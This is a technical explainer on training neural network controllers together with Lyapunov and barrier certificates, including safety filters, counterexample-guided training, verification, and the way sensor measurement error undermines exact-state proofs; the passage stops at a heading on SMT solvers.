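# Neural Lyapunov and barrier certificates learned together with a controller, and whether they hold under measurement noise

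## What do Lyapunov and barrier functions prove, and what do they assume about the sensors?

A feedback controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Control theory has two standard tools for proving that such a rule works. A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the machine settles at a chosen target, and a barrier function proves safety, meaning that it never enters a forbidden set of states. Both are called certificates. Each is a function of the machine's state that must satisfy certain inequalities. If the inequalities hold throughout a region, they prove stability or safety there without requiring a solution to the equations of motion.

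Finding a certificate by hand is hard for most nonlinear machines, so researchers train neural networks to serve as certificates, often together with a neural network controller. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys this work, which ranges from quadrotors flying through their own propeller wash to groups of more than 1,000 robots. The proofs usually assume that the controller reads the machine's true state. Real sensors always have some error, so it matters exactly where the proofs use this assumption.

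### The closed loop

Take a rod with a hinge at its lower end, a weight at the top and a motor at the hinge. This inverted pendulum is a common test problem of the field. The *plant* is the physical system under control, here the rod and its motor. Its *state* x is the list of numbers that, together with the future commands, fixes its future motion: the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The *controller* π maps the state to a command u, here a torque. Write J for the moment of inertia, b for friction and M for the torque that gravity exerts on the rod when it is horizontal. With a dot for the rate of change in time, the motion is

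θ̇ = ω,  J ω̇ = M sin θ − b ω + u.

These equations have the *control-affine* form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the command u enters linearly. Substituting u = π(x) gives the *closed loop*, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)π(x), whose motion depends only on the starting state. An *equilibrium* is a state that does not change under the closed loop. For the pendulum, the target equilibrium x* is upright and at rest, with zero torque. A digital controller acts at separate instants, so its plant has the discrete-time form x⁺ = F(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one step later.

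Starting states matter because the motor's torque is limited. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) caps the pendulum's motor torque at M/3. Gravity's torque on the rod, M sin θ, exceeds that cap once the rod leans more than about 19.5 degrees from upright, so the motor cannot hold the rod still at a steeper lean. A rod that starts there comes upright only if the controller makes good use of its momentum.

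### Lyapunov functions and the region they certify

An equilibrium is *stable* if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. A Lyapunov function V proves the latter with three conditions: V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and

V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) < 0 for x ≠ x*.

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the last line means that V always decreases as the closed loop moves. The survey by Dawson and colleagues compares V to energy, since a system that keeps losing energy must come to rest.

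Suppose a pendulum has no torque limit, and its controller cancels gravity and adds a spring-like pull, u = −M sin θ − kθ. Let V = ½kθ² + ½Jω². Then V̇ = kθω + ω(−kθ − bω) = −bω², which is never positive. The strict condition still fails, because V̇ is zero whenever the rod is momentarily at rest, even at a tilt. LaSalle's theorem covers this case. It shows that if V never rises on a bounded invariant set, trajectories starting there converge to the largest invariant set on which V stays constant. Under this controller, a tilted rod at rest starts moving at once, so that set contains only the upright position at rest. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves the corresponding theorems for plants that move in steps.

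In discrete time a difference replaces the derivative. Yang and colleagues use the form

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), with x⁺ = F(x, π(x)) and 0 < κ < 1.

Each step reduces V by at least a fraction κ, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, at most about half a percent remains after 50 steps.

The inequality rarely holds everywhere, so a proof usually covers only some starting states, which must be specified. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the closed loop converges to the target. It generally has no simple formula, but a certificate gives a subset of it. Let B be a bounded box around the target x*, and let S be the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ for a chosen level ρ. Suppose that the decrease condition holds throughout S and that one step from S never leaves B. If x is in S, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ and x⁺ is in B, so x⁺ is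 in S. The same argument applies to every later step, so S is a *forward invariant set*, meaning that trajectories starting in S never leave it. V also shrinks towards zero along each of these trajectories. Since V is continuous and positive everywhere in B except at x*, it can be near zero only near x*. Every trajectory from S therefore converges to the target.

The requirement about B is needed because a state can satisfy the decrease condition and still jump to a place where nobody has checked the inequality. A small example from the same paper shows how the choice of S affects the size of the certified region. The plant is x⁺ = x + 0.1u in two dimensions, with π(x) = −x and V(x) = |x|². Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and V by 0.81, so every point of the square [−1, 1]² stays in the square and converges. If S must be a sublevel set of V that lies inside the square, the largest region it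 can certify is the unit disc, which has area 3.14 and leaves out the corners of the square, whose area is 4.

### Barrier functions and the safety filter

Stability does not guarantee a safe route. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, points out that a robot can be certain to converge to its goal and still hit an obstacle on the way. Proving safety requires a separate function h, with h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe set C and h(x) = 0 on its boundary. (Some papers, including the survey by Dawson and colleagues, reverse the sign.) The proof must show that C is forward invariant.

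Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s. If ∇h does not vanish on the boundary, C is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. That settles whether a given closed loop is safe, but it gives a designer no guidance inside C, where a trajectory may be heading for the boundary at speed. Earlier barrier methods extended ḣ ≥ 0 to the whole safe set, which is much too strict: a robot under that rule could never move closer to a wall than it already was. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the rule to

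∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an *extended class-K function*, meaning it is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. The usual choice is linear, α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. Then ḣ ≥ −γh, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and h stays positive along any trajectory that starts with h positive. If the system starts outside C, where h is negative, the condition forces h to rise.

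For example, if a robot is at distance p from a wall and its command u is its velocity away from the wall, then ṗ = u. With h = p and γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≥ −p. The robot may approach the wall at up to two metres per second when it is two metres away, and at up to half a metre per second when it is half a metre away.

Suppose the pendulum's rod must not lean beyond θ_max. A working barrier function must involve the velocity as well as the angle. If h = θ_max² − θ², then ḣ = −2θω does not contain the torque, so no command can correct a violation at the instant it occurs. One option is h = c − V, where V is the Lyapunov function from the pendulum calculation and c = ½kθ_max². Wherever V ≤ c, the lean is at most θ_max, and under the controller from that calculation, ḣ = bω² ≥ 0. Every Lyapunov function yields barrier functions in this way, but Ames and colleagues warn against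 relying only on these, because they also keep the system inside every smaller sublevel set, and safety requires only the outermost one.

For a fixed controller one checks the barrier condition with u = π(x). If one requires only that some admissible u satisfies it at each state, h is a *control barrier function*, and a control Lyapunov function is the same idea for V. Such a function can correct an existing controller while the machine runs. A *safety filter* takes a proposed command u_nom and solves

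minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, and computers can solve it fast enough for real-time control. Without limits on u, the solution has a closed form. Let r = ∇h·(f + g u_nom) + α(h). If r ≥ 0, the filter leaves u_nom unchanged. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that brings r up to zero, in the direction of (∇h·g)ᵀ. For the robot near the wall, it returns the larger of u_nom and −γp. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) presents the filter in this form, with linear α and limits on the command. With such limits, a weak motor may have no command that satisfies the constraint, and then h is not a control barrier function for that machine.

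### Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states

Most tasks require both properties. In an adaptive cruise control example, the 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues combines a Lyapunov condition for the desired speed and a barrier condition for the distance to the car ahead in one quadratic program. The two can conflict, so the program may relax the Lyapunov condition, with a penalty, but never the barrier condition. This can cause deadlock, where the machine stops because no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

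A single function can prove both stability and safety. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) use a Lyapunov function with V ≤ c on the safe states and V > c on the unsafe ones, and require that some command achieves V̇ ≤ −λV with λ > 0. If a trajectory starts with V ≤ c and V never increases along it, it cannot reach an unsafe state.

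Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, state a discrete-time version for a goal region instead of a goal point. Its constants are levels β < β′ and a step size η > 0, and V has a lower bound v₀ < β. The conditions are:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
- V(x) − V(F(x, π(x))) ≥ η at every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β;
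- V(x) ≥ β′ at every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and falls, so it never reaches β′ and the system stays safe. V cannot keep falling by η at every step without passing its lower bound v₀, so the system enters the goal after at most (β − v₀)/η steps. The conditions do not guarantee that it stays there.

Combined certificates do not exist for every task. The original continuous-time definition requires that some command can decrease the function at every safe state except the target. In *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, Mestres and Cortés (2024) show that no smooth function can satisfy this definition if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar in open space. Intuitively, in the plane, the routes to the left and right of the pillar must divide somewhere behind it, and there a smooth V has a point with no downhill direction. Wang and colleagues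 require a decrease only where V ≤ β, so a certificate can leave out a patch behind the pillar. In *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) consider a bounded safe set with the target inside it. They prove, under mild conditions near the target, that a single certificate exists exactly when there is a Lyapunov–barrier pair such that, at each boundary point, some command strictly satisfies both conditions.

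### Where the true state enters

In the discrete-time Lyapunov condition, V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), the state x has three roles. The plant F moves from the true state regardless of the sensor readings. The function V is used in the proof, and the running machine need not compute it. Only π(x) depends on a sensor. If the controller receives a reading x̂ instead of x, the machine moves to F(x, π(x̂)), but the proved inequality is about F(x, π(x)). The same substitution applies to the Lyapunov–barrier conditions and to a barrier condition with a fixed controller.

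A safety filter depends more heavily on the sensor reading, because it uses the reading to compute h, ∇h, f and g at every control step. It therefore enforces the constraint at the measured state x̂, while safety depends on the constraint at the true state x. If a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall but its sensor reads 0.6 metres, the filter lets it move at 0.6 metres per second. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) write in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* that enforcing the barrier condition "requires exact knowledge of the state".

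Authors usually state the assumption that the controller knows the exact state. In the state-feedback setting of Yang and colleagues, the controller has "full access to the accurate state". Dawson and colleagues, in their survey, develop the theory for a fully observable state before they turn to imperfect measurements. An *exact-state certificate* is a certificate whose proof needs this assumption.

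### Four things called noise

Papers on robust control and robust learning use the word noise for errors that enter the loop at different points.

| Kind | What it alters | Next state | Pendulum example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process disturbance d | the plant's motion | F(x, π(x)) + d | a gust pushes the rod |
| Actuator error a | the command on its way to the plant | F(x, π(x) + a) | the motor delivers too little torque |
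| Measurement error e | the controller's reading | F(x, π(x + e)) | the angle sensor sits one degree off |
| Training-data noise | the learned functions, before the machine runs | F(x, π̃(x)), with π̃ the controller learned from flawed data | wrong angle labels on camera images |

Reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, has a similar division. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark, has separate modules that corrupt the observation, the action and the environment. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests trained controllers separately under Gaussian observation noise, Gaussian action noise and changes to the robot's mass. The paper notes that action noise can count as a perturbation of the environment. This is exact in a control-affine plant, where an actuator error a adds g(x)a to the state's rate of change. A wrong mass in the model also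 counts as a process disturbance, because it affects the motion but not the sensor reading.

Wang and colleagues use the term "state perturbations" for process disturbances, as defined in the table, though they list sensor noise among the causes. In their definition, the perturbation shifts the state the plant actually moves to, and the controller then reads that shifted state correctly.

The effect of noise in the training data depends on which component it affected. If it affected only the controller, training produces a different controller, and a proof about the finished network covers that controller. If it affected a learned model of the plant, the certificate describes the wrong plant. If it affected a network that estimates the state from camera images, it causes measurement error at run time. Dean and colleagues name imperfect training data as one source of such error.

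Their model of measurement error is the basic one. A sensor map s turns the state into an output y = s(x), perhaps an image, and an estimator turns y into a reading

x̂ = x + e.

The error e is unknown but lies in a known bounded set, most simply |e| ≤ ε. The bound assumes no probability distribution, so e may be a constant offset, vary with the state, or take the worst permitted value at every step. A small ε for one sensor does not guarantee a small ε for the whole state. If a pendulum's angle sensor is accurate to 0.001 radians and the controller computes velocity from two readings ten milliseconds apart, the sensor error alone can put the velocity off by 0.2 radians per second.

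### Lipschitz constants

The steeper the controller, the more a reading error can change its command. A controller π has *Lipschitz constant* L if |π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for all x and x′ in the region of interest. If the reading error e satisfies |e| ≤ ε, the command differs from the intended one by at most Lε.

We can find such a number for a small network with inputs θ and ω, hidden units z₁ = max(0, 2θ + ω) and z₂ = max(0, −2θ − ω), and output u = −3z₁ + 3z₂. Only one hidden unit is active at a time, and in both cases u = −6θ − 3ω. The smallest valid constant is therefore √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7, so if the reading is off by 0.01, the torque is off by at most about 0.067.

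Nobody can simplify the formula for a large network like this. Wang and colleagues use a standard upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound is valid when the activation function has Lipschitz constant 1, as max(0, z) and tanh do. In the small network the norms are √10 and √18, and their product is about 13.4, twice the true value. The bound is too large because it covers the case where both hidden units change the output at once, which never happens here. It is still a valid Lipschitz constant, but a proof that relies on it must allow for twice the change in torque that can occur.

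## How are a controller and its certificate trained together?

Training a controller first and searching for its certificate afterwards can fail even when the controller works, because the search covers only the functions that the chosen network or formula can represent. For example, in the plant x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, every trajectory converges to the origin if u is always zero. But the state (0, 1) first moves to (2, 0.5), which raises |x|² from 1 to 4.25, so no function of the form c|x|² can certify this controller. The controller u = −2x₂ cancels the coupling between the two states, so each step halves x and |x|² is a valid Lyapunov function. A search over both the controller and the certificate can find this solution.

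Joint training also needs no separate reward function, which reinforcement learning usually uses to describe good behaviour. Dawson and colleagues note that the certificate's conditions can supply the whole training signal. Given a model of the plant, a computer can measure how badly the two networks violate these conditions at any state, then adjust both networks to reduce the violation.

Before neural networks, the main automatic method was sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomial certificates by convex optimisation. It has trouble searching for a certificate V and a controller π together, because the decrease condition contains the product ∇V·gπ. The unknown coefficients of V then multiply those of π, and the problem is no longer convex. Gradient descent can work on such products directly, though it may fail to find a solution even when one exists.

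### Training against a solver's counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, combined a learner, which adjusts V and the controller, with a falsifier, which looks for states where they fail. Write [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, and put the target at the origin. The learner minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ( [−V(xᵢ)]₊ + [V̇(xᵢ)]₊ ) + V(0)²

over N sampled states xᵢ. Each term is zero where its Lyapunov condition holds and grows with the violation. The controller enters through V̇, so one gradient step can change both functions. V̇ uses the command π(xᵢ) for the exact sampled state. The same is true of every other loss in this section, so none of these methods trains the controller on wrong readings.

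V is a network with tanh units, because computing V̇ requires the derivative of V. The controller is usually linear. It starts as a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the linear controller u = −Kx that minimises a quadratic cost for the plant linearised around the target. Starting from random controller weights rarely worked.

A loss of zero on the samples doesn't show that the conditions hold at other states. The falsifier therefore uses dReal, an SMT solver, to search for a state with |x| ≥ r at which V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0. The small radius r excludes states near the target, where V̇ is so close to zero that numerical error would determine the result. If dReal proves that no such state exists, training ends. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which joins the training set for the next round. Because dReal works to a numerical tolerance, some of these counterexamples don't actually violate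 the conditions, but training on them does no harm. This loop is *counterexample-guided training*, often called CEGIS.

Chang and colleagues also added the average of |x| − αV(x) to the loss, with a tunable constant α. This term controls how fast V rises with distance from the target, and therefore how large a sublevel set fits inside the checked domain. For the pendulum, they proved the Lyapunov conditions out to a distance of 6 from the target, while a sum-of-squares certificate covered an ellipse with diameters 1.75 and 1.2. The other examples were a vehicle following a circular path, a hovering ducted fan with six states and a balancing robot with two links. Across the examples, the certified regions were 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of LQR.

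These results have weaknesses. For the fan and the linked robots, the experimenters relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in dReal. The pendulum's motor was also very strong, with a torque limit that Yang and colleagues put at 8.15 times the largest torque gravity can exert. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic error. Nothing forces the learned controller to give the correct command at the target, so the target may not be an equilibrium, in which case the convergence proof fails.

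### Networks that satisfy some conditions by construction

Yang and colleagues avoid this error by the way they build the controller. If φ is an ordinary network and u* is the command that holds the plant at the target x*, the controller is

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*),

where the clamp cuts the command off at the motor's limits. At x* the two network terms cancel and the output is exactly u*, whatever the weights. The certificate uses the same subtraction. With a second network ψ, a trainable matrix R and a small constant a > 0,

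V(x) = |ψ(x) − ψ(x*)| + ‖(aI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. V is zero at the target. Elsewhere the second term is positive, because aI + RᵀR is positive definite and never maps a nonzero vector to zero. Training can then concentrate on the decrease condition. The method also allows a simpler certificate, the quadratic function (x − x*)ᵀ(aI + RᵀR)(x − x*).

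Some architectures also ensure that V has no critical point away from the target. In continuous time V̇ = ∇V·ẋ, so V̇ is zero wherever ∇V is zero, and no controller can satisfy the decrease condition at a stray local minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), from 2024, rules out such points by setting V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν. This gives ½μ²|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²|x|² and, when G is differentiable, keeps ∇V away from zero everywhere except at the target. *PolarNet* (2026) presents a network with the same property as the first such design for learning Lyapunov functions, although PLNet came earlier.

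### Which states must satisfy the decrease condition?

Earlier methods first required V to decrease throughout a box B, and then certified the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside B. The first step is too strict because a large box may contain states from which the motor cannot bring the system back, and no certificate can satisfy the condition there. When Yang and colleagues tried this formulation on a six-state quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, their search always found violations.

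The second step certifies too small a region. In the earlier example, with x⁺ = x + 0.1u, π(x) = −x, V(x) = |x|² and B = [−1, 1]², it stops at ρ = 1, the smallest value of V on the edge of B, so it certifies only the unit disc, although every trajectory that starts in the square converges to the origin.

The replacement condition allows the region to reach the edge of the box. Let F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x), which is at most zero exactly when V falls by the required fraction κ. Every state x in B must satisfy

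(F(x) ≤ 0 and x⁺ ∈ B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A state with V(x) ≥ ρ lies outside the certified region, so it doesn't have to meet any other condition. In the example, with κ = 0.1, F(x) = 0.81|x|² − 0.9|x|² = −0.09|x|², and x⁺ = 0.9x stays in B, so the first alternative holds at every state of the square. V is at most 2 there, so with any ρ above 2 the certified region is the whole square.

To see why x⁺ must stay in B, suppose each step also rotates the state by 45 degrees. V still falls by the same factor, but the corner (1, 1) now moves to (0, 1.27), outside B. Only states within 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 of the origin are sure to stay inside, so ρ can be at most about 1.23, which is still more than the two-step method allows.

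### The training loop of Yang and colleagues

To turn the condition into a loss, let H(x⁺) be the distance by which the next state overshoots the sides of B, added up over the coordinates. With a weight c₀ > 0, the violation at x is

L(x) = [ min( [F(x)]₊ + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x) ) ]₊.

The loss is zero exactly when the condition holds. Because the loss uses the minimum of two quantities, gradient descent reduces whichever is smaller. If the first quantity is smaller, training adjusts the controller and V so that V falls and the next state lands in the box. If ρ − V(x) is smaller, training raises V(x) towards ρ, which pushes the state out of the certified region.

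Training can satisfy that second repair by raising V almost everywhere, which leaves only a tiny certified region. To discourage this, the designer picks states zᵢ that the region should cover and adds the sum of [V(zᵢ)/ρ − 1]₊ to the loss. The sum is zero once all of these states are inside the region. An irregular scatter of states can pull the region in conflicting directions. Yang and colleagues first place them on one level set of the LQR controller's Lyapunov function, and later just outside the region reached so far.

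Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Find the smallest value of V on the edge of B by gradient descent, and set ρ to γ times that value. A factor γ > 1 lets the sublevel set extend past the edge. In the single-integrator example, γ must exceed 2 to cover the square.
2. Start from random states in B and move each one in the direction in which L rises fastest. If a state leaves B, put it back at the nearest point of the box. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, a method that researchers also use to find inputs that fool image classifiers.
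3. Add the resulting states to the training set.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce L on the training set, plus the region term, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty indirectly lowers the networks' Lipschitz constants, which makes them easier to verify.

B starts small and grows during training. PGD can miss a violation, so a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists. But PGD takes much less computation than a solver, and the full verification has to run only once, after training.

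The networks are small. For the pendulum, the certificate has layers of 16, 16 and 8 units and the controller has four layers of 8. On the pendulum and a path-following vehicle, the certified regions strictly contained those of three earlier methods, including that of Chang and colleagues. Part of the gain is because two of the three had used smaller boxes. The new condition also certified a larger region than the two-step method when both were applied to the same trained networks, which is a cleaner comparison. A quadratic V also certified the quadrotor, on which the two-step formulation had failed.

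### Training a barrier network with the controller

The same kind of training can work for barrier functions, with different conditions. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trains a controller network and a barrier network h together. In the sign convention used here, it requires h ≥ 0 at every starting state, h < 0 at every unsafe state, and ḣ > 0 wherever h = 0. For a trajectory to go from a starting state to an unsafe state, h would have to fall below zero, and the third condition prevents this.

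The loss adds three terms, with margins τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃:

- [τ₁ − h(x)]₊ at sampled starting states;
- [h(x) + τ₂]₊ at sampled unsafe states;
- [τ₃ − ḣ(x)]₊ at sampled states where |h(x)| is below a small threshold.

The threshold is necessary because a sample almost never falls exactly on h = 0. The samples form a grid, and training needs neither simulated trajectories nor an LQR controller to start from. Both networks begin with random weights, and training restarts if the loss does not reach zero.

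The main example is a car that moves at constant speed 1 and should follow a straight line. Its state is the distance d from the line and the heading error θ, with ḋ = sin θ and θ̇ = −u. The car starts with |d| ≤ 1 and must keep |d| ≤ 5 and |θ| ≤ π/2. Five hidden units for the controller and ten for the barrier are enough. With all three margins at zero, training reached zero loss but an SMT solver rejected the result. Verification succeeded with τ₃ = 0.01.

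The verified controller kept the car safely within its limits but far from the line, because the barrier conditions do not require the car to approach it. Raising τ₂ to 0.8 reduced the distance, but the car still settled more than 0.5 from the line. The car came close to the line only after Zhao and colleagues added terms that require the closed loop to be nearly still at the target and to keep moving everywhere else. These terms encourage stability but do not prove it.

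A large margin on ḣ can also be misleading. Since ḣ = |∇h||ẋ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the motion, a fast-moving system can have a large ḣ while it moves almost parallel to the boundary. A small error in the computed gradient could reverse the sign of ḣ. A further loss term on cos φ alone addresses this by making trajectories cross the boundary region at a clear angle. The tool also produced verified controller-certificate pairs for a pendulum, an oscillator, a bicycle and an artificial three-state system.

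All these losses are sums over points. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the loss over whole sets of states, using bounds that cover every point in a set. A loss of zero then proves that the certificate is valid, so training and verification become one procedure.

### Where training starts and which states it samples

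Counterexamples help repair a controller and certificate that almost work, but they do not easily produce a working pair from scratch. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that joint training from random weights often fails, even if V is positive by construction. A random controller may make the closed loop unstable, in which case no V can certify stability. They first train the controller to imitate LQR, then fit V to that controller, and only then train the two together against counterexamples.

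Several kinds of certificate were compared on the pendulum and on a path-following vehicle. After training, the verified box was enlarged ring by ring while the weights stayed fixed. The table gives the average certified area over five runs.

| Certificate | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, enlarged box | Vehicle, original box | Vehicle, enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
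| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

A neural certificate is not always better than a quadratic one. The quadratic function beat the plain and convex networks in every column, and for the vehicle in the enlarged box it also beat the PLNet. The shape of the sublevel sets explains part of this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli still certify a sublevel set that lies inside the box, so a long, thin set touches the sides early and leaves most of the box uncovered. In a PLNet, a smaller ratio ν/μ makes the sets rounder. With μ = 0.5, lowering ν from 16 to 1 raised the pendulum's area in the enlarged box from 232 to 1,511, with one run per setting.

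Li and colleagues give up both the fixed box and the dependence on a good LQR controller. They work in continuous time and use a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. A suitable function is

W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ |x(t)|ⁿ dt ),

where x(t) is the trajectory from x, and a and n are positive constants. The integral adds up the system's distance from the target over time. It is zero for a trajectory that starts at the target and infinite for one that never settles there, so W rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. Computing it directly would require long simulations. Instead, the method simulates a short time T, as little as 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's own estimate of W at x(T) for the rest.

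The method also uses its estimate of W to choose where to sample. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so almost all random samples would miss it. The method picks some states where the estimate is clearly below 1, which lie inside the estimated region, and others where it is close to 1, which lie outside the region or near its edge. It needs both because the region could collapse if all the samples came from outside, and samples from inside alone would not push it to grow. At regular intervals, the program also simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and extends the box to the farthest states that the converging ones reach. A second stage of counterexample-guided training then removes the remaining violations.

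On the pendulum with a strong motor, the certified area averaged about 2,950, against 71 for the method of Yang and colleagues and 488 for the best earlier method. For the cart and pole, the certified volume was 306, against 0.93. The earlier methods used discrete time and fixed boxes, so these comparisons measure whole training procedures rather than one change, and tests that removed one part at a time are more informative. For the cart and pole, neither training with random sampling nor counterexample-guided training alone ever produced a working certificate. The first stage alone produced controllers that converged in simulation but failed verification, while the full procedure passed in every run.

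The largest gains are supported by weaker evidence. For a six-state quadrotor, the region was about 150,000 times larger than before, but it was checked only with a PGD search. For a twelve-state quadrotor, the evidence is a set of simulated trajectories.

### Certificates that depend on a changing parameter

The methods so far assume a plant whose equations never change. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and a worn motor delivers less torque. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, give both networks an extra input p, a changing quantity that the machine can measure, so that the controller becomes π(x, p) and the certificate V(x, p). V can now change even if the state does not, so its rate of change has a second part:

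V̇ = ∇ₓV·ẋ + ∇ₚV·ṗ.

The decrease condition must hold for every permitted p and ṗ. Since ṗ enters the condition linearly, checking its extreme values is enough, and there are two of these for one parameter and eight for three. A state belongs to the certified region only if V(x, p) ≤ ρ for every permitted p.

The controller starts by imitating a different LQR design for each p. Training first searches the whole domain for counterexamples, then concentrates on the sublevel set and enlarges it. In the pendulum test, the motor's effectiveness varied between 20 and 100 per cent. The estimated region covered every angle and was much larger than the one found by a sum-of-squares method. In the quadrotor test, p was a wind-like force with three components, and the controller was given its exact value.

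These certificates are unproven because, according to the paper, existing verifiers cannot directly handle a region defined by a maximum over p. In both tests, about 1 per cent of a million states selected by PGD still violated the decrease condition, although all of the million or more simulated trajectories converged. The controller also depends on a measurement of p, and an error in p changes the command just as an error in x does.

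### Learning from a stable surrogate

In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) train the controller and Lyapunov function together without searching for counterexamples. At each state, they compare the closed loop with a corrected copy that is stable by construction, and they train the networks to make the correction unnecessary.

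Let v(x) = f(x) + g(x)π(x) be the actual motion, q = ∇V/|∇V| the direction in which V rises fastest, and ω(x) > 0 a required rate of descent, which is also a trained network. The surrogate motion is

v̂ = v − q[q·v + ω]₊.

If the actual motion already decreases V fast enough, the correction e = [q·v + ω]₊ is zero and the surrogate equals the actual system. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough motion in the uphill direction q, so V always decreases along the surrogate. The real plant may not be able to make this correction, because its motor can't necessarily push in that direction. The training loss is the average of e².

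The controller resembles the safety filter described earlier. It starts with the linear command −Kx and computes the shortfall m = ∇V·(f − gKx) + |∇V|ω, the amount by which that command misses the required decrease. With b = (∇V·g)ᵀ and a small constant c > 0, the full command is

u = −Kx − b[m]₊/(|b|² + c).

The constant prevents division by zero where the command has no effect on V. However, substituting u into V̇ shows that the constant also leaves a fraction c/(|b|² + c) of the shortfall where m is positive. The controller can remove most of the shortfall where b is large but almost none where b is close to zero, so training has to reshape V to decrease there without relying on the command.

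The system can be stable even if the correction never reaches zero. If the linear controller guarantees convergence from a small ball around the target, and the correction e is smaller than the required descent ω everywhere outside that ball, then every trajectory converges. This is because V̇ ≤ −|∇V|(ω − e), so V still falls wherever e < ω.

In a two-state example with a destabilising cubic term, LQR converged from 4 of 12 starting states inside the training square, while the learned controller converged from all 12. The learned controller also converged from 12 starting states outside the square, with each of five random seeds. Two standard controllers built from a known Lyapunov function did equally well, so the learned controller's advantage is that it doesn't need that function to be supplied. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with an unstable equilibrium, a strict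 choice of ω led to commands as large as 8,614. Reducing the required rate far from the target lowered the peak to 28.7 but doubled the settling time, from 6.0 to 12.6 seconds. The theory does not bound the command, and Pauli and Barreau did not verify the condition e < ω. They checked the decrease condition on a grid of states and found violations only near the target.

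## What does verification prove, and what does sampling leave open?

Training can stop when a search finds no more violations of the certificate's conditions, but verification has to show that none exist. For the discrete-time Lyapunov conditions, this means showing that from every state in the box B with V(x) < ρ, V falls by at least the required amount and the next state stays in B. SMT solvers, mixed-integer solvers and bound-propagation verifiers can do this.

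One small example is enough to compare them. Take a plant with a single state, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, so that x grows by 20 per cent per step without control. The motor can supply at most one unit in either direction, and the controller applies u = −2x until it reaches that limit. For x ≥ 0, this controller is a network with one hidden unit:

h = max(0, 2x − 1),  u = −2x + h.

With V(x) = |x|, the next state is x⁺ = −0.8x + h, and V changes in one step by

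D(x) = |−0.8x + h| − x.

The task is to prove that D(x) < 0 for every x between 0.1 and 0.9. This is true because the largest value of D on that interval is −0.02, at x = 0.1.

### SMT solvers and their tolerance

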